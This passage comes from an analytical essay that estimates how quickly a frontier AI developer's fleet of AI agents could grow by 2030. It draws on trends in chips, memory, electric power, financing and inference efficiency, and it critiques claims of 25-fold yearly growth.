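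A developer does not control all the computing that runs its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, which may add as much as 25 per cent to the computing OpenAI uses directly. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its estimate for OpenAI, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, about a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them.

Customers are also competing for the chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that, by rough measures, demand for tokens had been growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. The hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by around 30 per cent during the year. The more customers will pay, the more income a developer gives up when it keeps chips for its own agents.

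Developers do seem willing to give some of it up. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month in the autumn of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That growth can't last long, since a year of monthly doublings would multiply the value by 4,096. We also can't tell from the value at customers' prices how many chips are involved.

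The leading company in AI 2027's scenario runs its research agents on 6 per cent of its computing power, while Aschenbrenner assumed half. These seem reasonable lower and upper limits for a developer that wants to stay in business and keep improving its models. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the range would be about 100,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents.

### How fast the capacity to run agents is growing

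Counting H100-equivalents understates how quickly the capacity to run agents has grown, because the unit measures arithmetic and leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, for example, although it has 76 per cent more memory than an H100. The growth rate therefore depends on what one measures:

| What is growing | Times per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | 3.3 | Since 2022 |
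| Rated 8-bit computing power | 2.6 | One year, published November 2026 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 | Trend as of May 2026 |
| Tokens from a fixed model at a fixed context length | 3.4 | Trend as of May 2026 |
| Capacity to run agents with long contexts | 4.6 | One year, published November 2026 |

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Epoch AI estimated the total by multiplying the number of chips shipped each quarter by the bandwidth in the manufacturers' specifications. The result was 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 each year. Some of these chips may not have been running yet.

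If memory bandwidth keeps growing faster than arithmetic, it will at some point stop limiting capacity, which can then grow only as fast as arithmetic does. Epoch AI therefore expected capacity to grow at close to the bandwidth rate for a while, particularly for long contexts, and at the slower arithmetic rate in the long run. When it modelled the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, it estimated capacity growth of about 3.4 times a year for both short and long contexts.

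The 4.6 in the table comes from Li's index, which assumes even longer contexts and also accounts for how quickly chips pass data to each other. It is probably the closest of these measures to what an AI workforce on long tasks would need. But it covers a single year in which much better chips arrived, so it is hard to know whether growth will continue at that rate. Over four years, growth of 2.6 times a year would multiply capacity by 46, and growth of 4.6 times a year would multiply it by almost 450.

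Context length affects current capacity as well as its growth. At the end of 2025, the world's newest Nvidia chips made up about 40 per cent of all AI computing power. An estimate based on the Kimi K2.6 model suggests that they could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. With 128,000 tokens to read, they could write only 500 million a second, a fortieth as many. OpenAI's inference chips had about a ninth of the computing power of these Nvidia chips, so in proportion they could have written 5 trillion to 190 trillion tokens a day, depending on context length.

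The low end of that range is probably too low for agents. It assumes that the chips process all 128,000 tokens anew for each request, but an agent can often cache what it has already read. Even so, an estimate based only on arithmetic could be several times too high for a workforce of agents on long tasks.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and a package that joins the two. Most companies use a packaging process called CoWoS, run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of both the world's CoWoS capacity and its high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced processors.

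These numbers imply a second limit, lower than the one on developers' shares. AI companies can still bid for processors that would have gone into phones and other devices, but they have almost no one left to outbid for memory and packaging. Adding more computing power therefore requires more factories or more computing power from each package. Estimated CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month (wafers are the discs on which companies make chips) at the end of 2023 to 37,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, growing about 2.6 times and then 1.9 times. Computing power has grown faster than the number of wafers because each new generation of chip does more.

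Memory accounted for 63 per cent of the cost of a chip's components by May 2026, up from 52 per cent at the start of 2024. TSMC said it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

None of this has stopped growth so far. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months earlier. Much of that increase came from a new, more powerful chip, as the number of chips shipped rose by only about 65 per cent.

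### Electric power

OpenAI's 1.9 GW could power roughly 1.5 million average American homes. The company internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power use would grow 2.5-fold each year, a little slower than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year.

The number of H100-equivalents that OpenAI runs per megawatt has grown by about a third a year. If this continued, 12 GW would run about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. AI 2027 made a similar forecast in early 2025 by a different method. It projected a world stock of 100 million by December 2027, with the two or three largest users each having 15 to 20 per cent, or 15 to 20 million. At the end of 2025, world sales were roughly in line with that forecast.

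The same trends are much less plausible if extended to 2030. In the fifth year of the example above, the developer has 1.6 billion H100-equivalents, which would need around 420 GW even if chips keep becoming a third more energy-efficient each year. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that demand from all the world's data centres could reach 156 GW by 2030, according to The Information. That projection may well be too low, but one company is unlikely to use nearly three times as much. Growth in a developer's computing power will therefore probably fall below four times a year before 2030, unless chips become much more efficient than the trend suggests.

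### Finance

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the figure at up to $50 billion. Going from 1.9 to 12 GW would therefore cost $380 to $500 billion. OpenAI doesn't need to have that money itself, but whoever provides it will want a reason to think that OpenAI can pay the rent for years.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at how Anthropic dealt with this. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt that others had raised for the purpose. The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to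 Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom makes up most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The lenders charge 5.75 per cent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion it does not support, which is repaid last.

The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity, and Google has promised to cover some of the rent if the company leasing the data centres for Anthropic fails to pay.

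Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so the loans look safer now than when they were made. But Anthropic's own promise to pay, together with the resale value of the chips, was enough for only 13 per cent of the chip debt, so the case is evidence about Broadcom's and Google's credit at least as much as about Anthropic's. Broadcom and its partners, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 GW in this way by 2028. On the same terms, Broadcom could be liable for about $500 billion, less whatever the developers had already repaid. Lenders might no longer treat such a guarantee as safe, especially as a slump in AI would reduce both Broadcom's sales and its customers' ability to pay.

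The Information already describes capital, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck in the expansion. Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build much of the computing capacity that AI developers rent. In mid-2026, they were on course to be investing more by the third quarter than their operations bring in.

The limit looks tighter for the industry as a whole. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the industry's computing power, fourfold growth in their computing would require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8 per cent of today's world output. Epoch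 AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

If investment instead stayed at its 2027 level, developers would still add more and better chips every year. Suppose the amount of computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year through 2027, and a dollar then buys 30 per cent more computing power each year, as it has in the past. The world's stock of computing power would grow about fourfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow almost sixteenfold over the same period.

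## How fast the cost of running AI is falling

A developer can also enlarge its AI workforce without adding chips by finding ways to do the same work with less computing. Published estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper range from about 2.5 to 900 times a year. Much of that range exists because people use "cost" to mean four different things.

Developers charge a price per token for the text their models read and write. This price is easy to look up, but it is a poor guide to the cost of a piece of work because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of circuit analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, which has the same price per token.

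The price of a fixed level of performance is the least a customer has to pay on a given date for work of a given standard, such as a certain score on a science exam. It should account for how many tokens each model uses, and it assumes that the customer switches to the cheapest model.

Inference efficiency doubles when the same work, at the same level of performance, takes half as many computing operations.

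The cost of a frontier task is the cost of running one of the newest models on the hardest work it can do. That work gets harder with each new model, so this cost can rise while the other three fall.

The growth of an AI workforce is the growth in a developer's computing power multiplied by the growth in inference efficiency. A developer with three times the computing power, whose models need half as much computing for the same job, can do six times as much work. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a study of the computing used in training, found that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply in this way and that both are large enough to matter. Prices don't belong in the calculation, because they also depend on what chips cost and the seller's profit margin.

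Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mixed these quantities up. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. As evidence, he gave a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is a roughly 50-fold fall per year, so the two figures can't measure the same quantity.

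### Where the savings come from

Developers can save computing by using smaller models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which usually makes it much better than training on ordinary text alone would. Developers also train small models on far more text than would make sense if they only wanted to save computing during training, because the extra training happens once and the smaller model saves computing every time it runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computing for training can make a model about ten times cheaper to run. That would often be worthwhile for a developer planning a very large AI workforce, but the developer would first need enough chips for the extra training.

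Sparse models also cut the cost of running AI, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It therefore does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. The saving is smaller against a conventional model of equal quality, which would probably need fewer than 671 billion parameters. The chips also have to hold all of R1's parameters in memory.

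Developers can reduce the memory a model needs by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantization. R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits, though the lower precision may make it less accurate. Recent chips can also do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, a French press report, gives quantization and distillation as two of the reasons prices have fallen.

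Caching matters most for agents. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to its context. The chips would process about 5 million tokens in total if they reprocessed the whole context at every step, but only 100,000 if they kept the results of earlier steps.

Batching means serving many users at once, so that the chip reads the model from memory once for all of them. The chip in the earlier example holds 20 gigabytes of a model and 10 gigabytes of context for each agent. With one agent, it reads 30 gigabytes for every token it writes. With 28 agents, it reads 300 gigabytes for 28 tokens, or about 11 gigabytes per token, nearly a threefold saving. If the contexts were a hundredth as long, the saving would be about 25-fold. Batching therefore helps a chatbot answering short questions much more than it helps agents on long tasks. Better scheduling software adds to the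 saving by starting a new request as soon as another finishes, instead of waiting for the slowest one in the group.

Models can also learn to reason less. Many recent ones write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which is often unnecessary. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) tested language models on finding relevant documents, and reasoning accounted for 28 to 81 per cent of the cost of the models that used it. With reasoning turned off, four of six models did as well or better while writing 54 to 96 per cent fewer tokens, but the other two did worse. A small model built only for search cost 11 cents to run on the same benchmark, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $154 and scored 0.4 points higher.

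Some of these savings will run out. The estimate of OpenAI's token output implied that its chips run at about 12 per cent of their rated speed, so better batching and scheduling could make them at most eight times more productive. Developers can repeat the step from 8 bits to 4 only once or twice. Smaller models seem the most likely source of further gains, because nobody knows how few parameters a given job requires.

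### How fast prices have fallen

According to an often-quoted figure from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024 (reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*). That is a drop of more than 280-fold in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year.

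Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI made a broader comparison in 2025, using six benchmarks and about three years of models. They chose levels of performance that well-known models had reached and measured how quickly the price of matching them fell. For GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year. Across all the levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue. A very high annual rate can also come from a brief drop. For example, a price that drops 5.5-fold in three months is falling at a rate of about 900-fold a year.

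Cottier and colleagues compared prices per million tokens, which overstates how much a customer saves if the cheaper models write more tokens to reach the same score. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, avoided this problem by counting the tokens each model used. They used five benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, harder mathematics (FrontierMath), PhD-level science questions, chess puzzles and puzzles based on unfamiliar games. For every score on each benchmark, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date since 2023. On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

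The rate varied by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on the games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost fell much faster in the example that received most attention. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on the science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The cost therefore fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is about six times the average rate.

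The cost of a given level of performance also fell faster when that level was new. When a model first reached a level, the cost of that level was falling by 66 per cent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it was falling by 32 per cent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up. The price can then fall faster than the cost of producing the work, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out.

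Emberson and Roodman acknowledge other weaknesses in the study, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Developers may train models specifically to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make a cheap model look more capable than it is. Customers also don't switch to the cheapest model every month, so they save less than calculated. The slowdown with age appeared in only three of the five benchmarks. I would still trust the 13-fold figure more than the 40-fold or 900-fold ones, because it counts tokens and averages over many levels of performance.

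### From prices to computing

Price falls overstate gains in efficiency because they also reflect a more competitive market, as Epoch AI notes. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects. They found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, then made two adjustments to estimate how much the computing needed for it had fallen.

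They first looked only at open-weight models. Any company with chips can run such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of renting the chips. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in what a dollar of hardware can do, about 1.3-fold. This left a gain in inference efficiency of about threefold a year. For the PhD-level science questions, the estimate was 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Over four years, that range compounds to a gain of between about 6-fold and 2,000-fold.

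The result depends somewhat on the hardware adjustment. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought rose about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Using 1.49 instead of 1.3 would lower the result from 3.22 to about 2.8.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this estimate measures the right quantity but is weak, because it comes from a small number of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025. So he combines it with three estimates of how quickly better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for training. He expresses all four in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. A doubling is 0.69 log points, and a 3.22-fold change is 1.17.

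| Estimate | Log points a year | Times a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models, at a fixed science score | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Training image-recognition models | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on a model's scale | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5 | |

Tadepalli puts a range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year around the average, or about 1.5- to 7.5-fold. The weights in the average are a matter of judgement. Without the last and lowest estimate, the average would be close to threefold a year.

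It is also unclear how well training estimates carry over to running a model. Suppose a better algorithm reaches the same quality with a quarter of the training computing, by using half as many parameters and half as much text. Each token then takes half as much computing to produce, so a fourfold gain in training is only a twofold gain in running. By the same reasoning, a 2.7-fold yearly gain in training would be about a 1.6-fold gain in running. But training estimates leave out savings from caching, batching and shorter reasoning, so they could understate the gain in running as easily as overstate it.

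Emberson and Roodman's data allow a rough check of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Two years after a model first reaches a level of performance, little of any early premium should remain, and the cost of that performance is falling 4.7-fold a year. Dividing by 1.49 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves 3.2-fold, almost exactly what Gundlach and colleagues found. The match is probably partly luck, but the two estimates use different methods and mostly different models.

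Efficiency may grow faster than this just after models reach a new level of performance. Thinner profits can't explain all of a 75-fold annual fall in price, because a seller with a 70% profit margin can cut its price only about threefold before it loses money. Some of the rest may come from training models for the benchmarks, and some is probably a real saving from replacing the large model that first reached the level with a small one that can match it. For a workforce whose tasks stay the same over several years, 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year is a reasonable central estimate.

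### Counting the chips twice

Multiplying the growth in a developer's computing power by the fall in price would overstate the growth of its AI workforce. For example, over one year a hypothetical developer replaces 100,000 old chips with 100,000 new ones, each three times as powerful and twice as expensive to rent. Its models also become 2.5 times more efficient, and competition forces it to lower its mark-up.

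| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (old chip = 1) | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 times higher |
| Tasks an hour per unit of computing power | 10 | 25 | 2.5 times higher |
| Tasks an hour in total | 1 million | 7.5 million | 7.5 times higher |
| Rent per chip per hour | $2 | $4 | 2 times higher |
| Cost of a task to the developer | 20 cents | 5.3 cents | 3.75 times lower |
| Mark-up | 100% | 20% | |
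| Price of a task to the customer | 40 cents | 6.4 cents | 6.25 times lower |

The workforce does 7.5 times as much work (3 × 2.5). Multiplying the growth in computing power by the fall in price gives almost 19, which is 2.5 times too high. A factor of 1.5 of the error comes from the extra computing that each dollar buys, which the threefold growth in computing power already includes. The other factor of 1.67 comes from the lower mark-up, which doesn't produce any work.

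Multiplying the growth in spending by the fall in cost per task can give the right answer. The developer's spending on chips doubled and its cost per task fell 3.75-fold, which again gives a 7.5-fold increase in the number of tasks it can run. An analyst who knows only the price has to allow for the change in mark-up. This is harder when companies sell below cost to win customers, because the price then falls without any saving in computing.

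The error can be much larger with published figures. If inference efficiency grows 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year, using the 13-fold fall in price instead overstates the workforce's growth four- to fivefold in the first year. Over four years, the overstatement is 270- to 720-fold, enough to turn an estimate of a few million workers into one of more than a billion.

### Why the newest models are still expensive

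Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. One reason, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, is that reasoning models do better on many tasks when more is spent on running them. Developers and customers who want the best result therefore have a reason to spend more.

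When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it cut the price of storing text in the model's cache by 75 per cent. But the average task on Artificial Analysis's tests cost $3.69, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). The same report found that mid-priced models had about 90 per cent of the capability at a sixth of the cost.

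*Razavi-Bench* shows the same pattern within a single test. A model could score about 88 per cent for less than $3 in total, and about 95 per cent for around $8. Reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, cost another $20. Nearly two thirds of the questions had become easy enough for some model to answer reliably for about a cent each. But the cost of a correct answer to the same question had risen since before 2026, because answers had lengthened faster than token prices had fallen.

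It is hard to tell whether the cost of a completed task is rising more generally. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it wrote on a fixed set of tests, and adjusted for quality. The resulting index rose by 0.31 a year from April 2025, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45, so the cost may have risen or fallen. Two thirds of the observations also relied on token counts taken after the dates they describe. The data are of little use for checking the 13-fold figure, because they covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be cheapest at some level.

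The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the way AI now improves will keep raising its running costs. The gu-log blog post *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his exchange with Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer. A developer pays for training once but pays for the extra thinking every time the model does a task. If most progress comes this way, better AI workers will also cost more to run, so a developer will be able to run fewer of them.

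Denain replied that the expense is temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, for example, newer models could match an older model's score with much less reasoning.

Both can be right, since Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of the best models at each date and Denain with how the cost of a given ability changes afterwards. Which matters more depends on the job. A company that needs its invoices processed correctly can wait for the price to fall and then keep using models of the same standard. In AI research or cybersecurity, where rivals may be using something better, last year's standard may not be good enough, so the developer may have to keep paying for the best models.

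Denain's rate is also a fall in price, so it is too fast to use when estimating how many AI workers a fixed stock of chips can run. If a new ability needs 100 times too much computing to be practical, it would become practical in two years if the computing needed fell 10-fold each year, but in four years if inference efficiency rose 3.2-fold each year.

Agents may add to costs because they call a model many times to finish one task. Clubic reports that the research firm Gartner expects the cost of running an agent-based process to rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models.

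Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. If the first such system instead needed 100 times as much computing for a day's work, the same chips would support 200,000 researchers. Growth at Gundlach and colleagues' rates would produce that 100-fold increase in one and a half to four years, if prices tracked computing. With no new chips and a 3.2-fold gain in efficiency each year, OpenAI would need about four years to go from 200,000 researchers to 20 million.

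## What the trends imply for 2030

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million AI workers describes OpenAI in about October 2025, which is 5.25 years before the end of 2030. To match the 3.6 billion people in work by then, that workforce would have to grow 514-fold. Growth of about 3.3 times a year would do it, since 3.3 multiplied by itself 5.25 times is a little over 500. The required rate depends heavily on where in Epoch AI's interval the true starting number lies:

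| AI workers in October 2025 | Yearly growth to match the US labour force (170 million) | To match knowledge workers (1 billion) | To match everyone in work (3.6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 3.2 times | 4.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 7 million | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 300 million | Already larger | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

Using the whole labour force of 3.8 billion instead barely changes the last column.

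### Three scenarios

Besides growth in computing power and inference efficiency, a projection has to allow for a developer that keeps moving its AI workers to newer models that write more tokens for each task, which slows the growth in their number. In symbols, the number of workers after *t* years is

workers at the start × (C × E ÷ T)ᵗ

where C is the yearly growth in inference computing power, E the yearly growth in inference efficiency, and T the yearly growth in tokens per task from moving to newer models.

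For C, 2.5 is a reasonable long-run figure because Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of chips sold is growing at about that rate. Using this figure assumes that the developer keeps the same share of the world's chips and uses the same fraction of them for inference. For E, 2.5 is at the lower end of the central range for efficiency. The threefold value for T is only an illustration, because nobody has measured T well.

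| Scenario, starting from 7 million | Yearly growth | Passes the US labour force | Passes everyone in work | Workers at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power only | 2.5 times | Early 2029 | Mid-2032 | 860 million |
| Better efficiency as well | 6.25 times | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 | 106 billion |
| Tokens per task also triple each year | 2.1 times | Early 2030 | Early 2034 | 330 million |

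The third scenario is consistent with the second because the efficiency gain, which already includes any change in the number of tokens, applies only to work at a fixed standard. If the developer always used the newest model instead, and that model reasoned for three times as long as the last one, the extra reasoning would more than cancel the 2.5-fold gain. The workers would be better, but there would be fewer of them than in the first scenario.

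The second scenario's 106 billion AI workers would be nearly 30 for every human worker, but this figure is more an illustration of how quickly compounding growth becomes extreme than a prediction. The early 2029 date is more plausible because it requires surprisingly few chips. OpenAI would have about 25 million H100-equivalents by then, not much more than the 20 million that its power forecast implies for the end of 2027. The efficiency gain is doubtful, because each H100-equivalent used for inference would have to support about 330 AI workers, up from about 15 in 2025.

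### Is 2.5 times a year realistic for one developer?

Growth of 2.5 times a year is probably too low for the next year or two. It would give OpenAI about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, while its planned spending implies 5 to 7 million. Over the whole period to 2030, the rate looks about right. Starting from 1.1 million, it would bring OpenAI to about 135 million at the end of 2030, using about 35 GW if chips keep getting more energy-efficient at the recent rate. If OpenAI reaches 20 million at the end of 2027, its stock would then need to grow only 1.9 times a year to reach that total.

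The money is harder to find, though the amount needed is not implausible. If a dollar keeps buying 49 per cent more computing power each year, as in Epoch AI's data, computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year while spending grows about 1.7-fold. OpenAI's cloud spending would then rise from $16 billion in 2025 to roughly $220 billion in 2030, or to $430 billion if a dollar bought only 30 per cent more each year. If computing power instead quadrupled every year, it would cost about $2.3 trillion in 2030, even with the 49 per cent annual improvement.

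In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI projects that the number of tokens the world can produce with a fixed model will grow 3.4 times a year until 2032. A developer that kept pace with that growth, but made no efficiency gains, would pass 3.6 billion AI workers in late 2030, about 20 months earlier than at 2.5 times a year. Hardware growth alone could therefore make the claim true on time. But the 3.4-fold trend is faster than recent growth in chip sales, and investment would have to more than double every year to sustain it until 2030.

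If each wrote 2.7 million tokens a day, the figure behind Epoch AI's central estimate, 3.6 billion AI workers would write about 110 billion tokens a second. All AI providers together were processing about 5 billion a second, including the text their models read, according to an Exponential View estimate cited by Epoch AI. One developer would therefore need to process more than 20 times that total, or use workers that needed far fewer tokens.

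### A check against memory

Li and Bye provide another way to test these trends. They estimate from the world's supply of memory through 2027 that 33 to 171 million frontier agents could run at once. A developer with 15 per cent of that memory, the top of the range for OpenAI's share of the world's chips in 2025, could run about 5 to 26 million agents. At 4.2 full-time workers per agent, that is equivalent to 21 to 108 million workers.

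The scenario with growth of 6.25 times a year gives about 430 million workers at the end of 2027, which is 4 to 21 times as many as the memory estimate gives. The gap is wider when the two are compared on the same basis. The memory estimate counts forty-hour weeks, and counted that way the 430 million would be about 600 million. The memory estimate also assumes that every chip runs agents, while the trend starts from a company that used 44 per cent of its chips for inference. Adjusting for both differences makes the trend 13 to 66 times too high.

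Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of model. The trend includes a nearly eightfold gain in efficiency over the 2.25 years to the end of 2027, whereas the memory estimate uses frontier models roughly as they are now. Growth in computing power alone would give 55 million workers, which is within the range of 21 to 108 million. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the efficient open-weight model in Li and Bye's other calculation, the same 15 per cent share would support 1.2 billion workers. The trend falls between the frontier-model and DeepSeek estimates, as it might if a developer gave easier jobs to more efficient models.

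Reducing arithmetic also helps less when agents' caches fill the memory. *TripleKV* (2026) describes experiments in which 20 agents running at once needed 127 gibibytes (GiB) for their caches, about 6 GiB each, but the chip had only 32 GiB available for them. With standard software, up to half of the active agents on average were waiting for their caches to reload from slower memory, and halving the arithmetic per token would have done little for them.

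Caches can be even larger in commercial use. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) follows a service over eight days and finds a peak of 11,358 live sessions, with caches of up to 502 terabytes in total. That is about 44 gigabytes a session, more than four times the cache size in the earlier example of a 300-gigabyte chip. This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that each session keeps its largest cache in fast memory from its first request to its last, even during pauses that can last for days. An operator can serve more agents by moving idle caches out of fast memory, though this adds some waiting.

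Developers can shrink the cache too. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about 33 kilobytes per token, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, which is a third of what the earlier example assumed. If such gains continue, memory will limit an AI workforce less than it does now. Buying more memory is a slower solution. Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that analysts expect supply to meet only about 60 per cent of demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027.

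Speed could also account for some of the gap, because the memory estimate ignores it. An agent that worked ten times as fast as a person would be worth 42 full-time workers. To close the gap through speed alone, before adjusting for the chips that do other work, agents would have to work 6 to 29 times as fast as people. Such speeds are possible for writing code, but much less likely for jobs where the agent waits for tests, replies or other software.

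The memory estimate seems the better guide for a workforce that does long tasks with the newest models. By that estimate, one developer would have tens of millions of AI workers at the end of 2027. Several hundred million is plausible only if small models can do most of the work.

### The argument for growth of 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue for much faster growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They are interested in how quickly the world's total AI research effort grows, but the same calculation would apply to one developer with a constant share of the chips. It has three steps:

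1. The computing used to train the largest models grows about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality about threefold a year. Together they raise "effective training compute" by more than 10 times a year.
2. Each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given quality, so inference efficiency also improves about 10 times a year.
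3. The computing power available for inference grows about 2.5 times a year, and 10 × 2.5 gives an "AI population" that grows 25 times a year.

They add that the rate could be 75-fold a year if it includes a further threefold gain from methods that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompting and tool use.

The second step is the weak one. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a study of a simple board game, in which 10 times more training cut the computing needed during play by a factor of about 15. But for language models, their footnote gives the rule described earlier, by which a fourfold gain in training only halves the computing needed to run a model. Under that rule, a tenfold gain cuts the computing by a factor of only 3.2, and the AI population grows 7.9-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

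Their other evidence is a fall in price. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, later did better on a broad test of knowledge for about 4 cents. The price fell 500-fold, or about 10-fold a year. But GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion, so the arithmetic per token fell only 22-fold, or about threefold a year. This is close to the rate given by the footnote's rule and to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.2. Only some of the remaining fall in price would let a fixed stock of chips run more workers.

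Growth of 25 times a year also fails the memory check. At that rate, OpenAI's 7 million workers would become about 175 million by October 2026 and nearly 10 billion by the end of 2027. That exceeds Li and Bye's highest count for the entire world, which is equivalent to 8 billion using the cheaper model.

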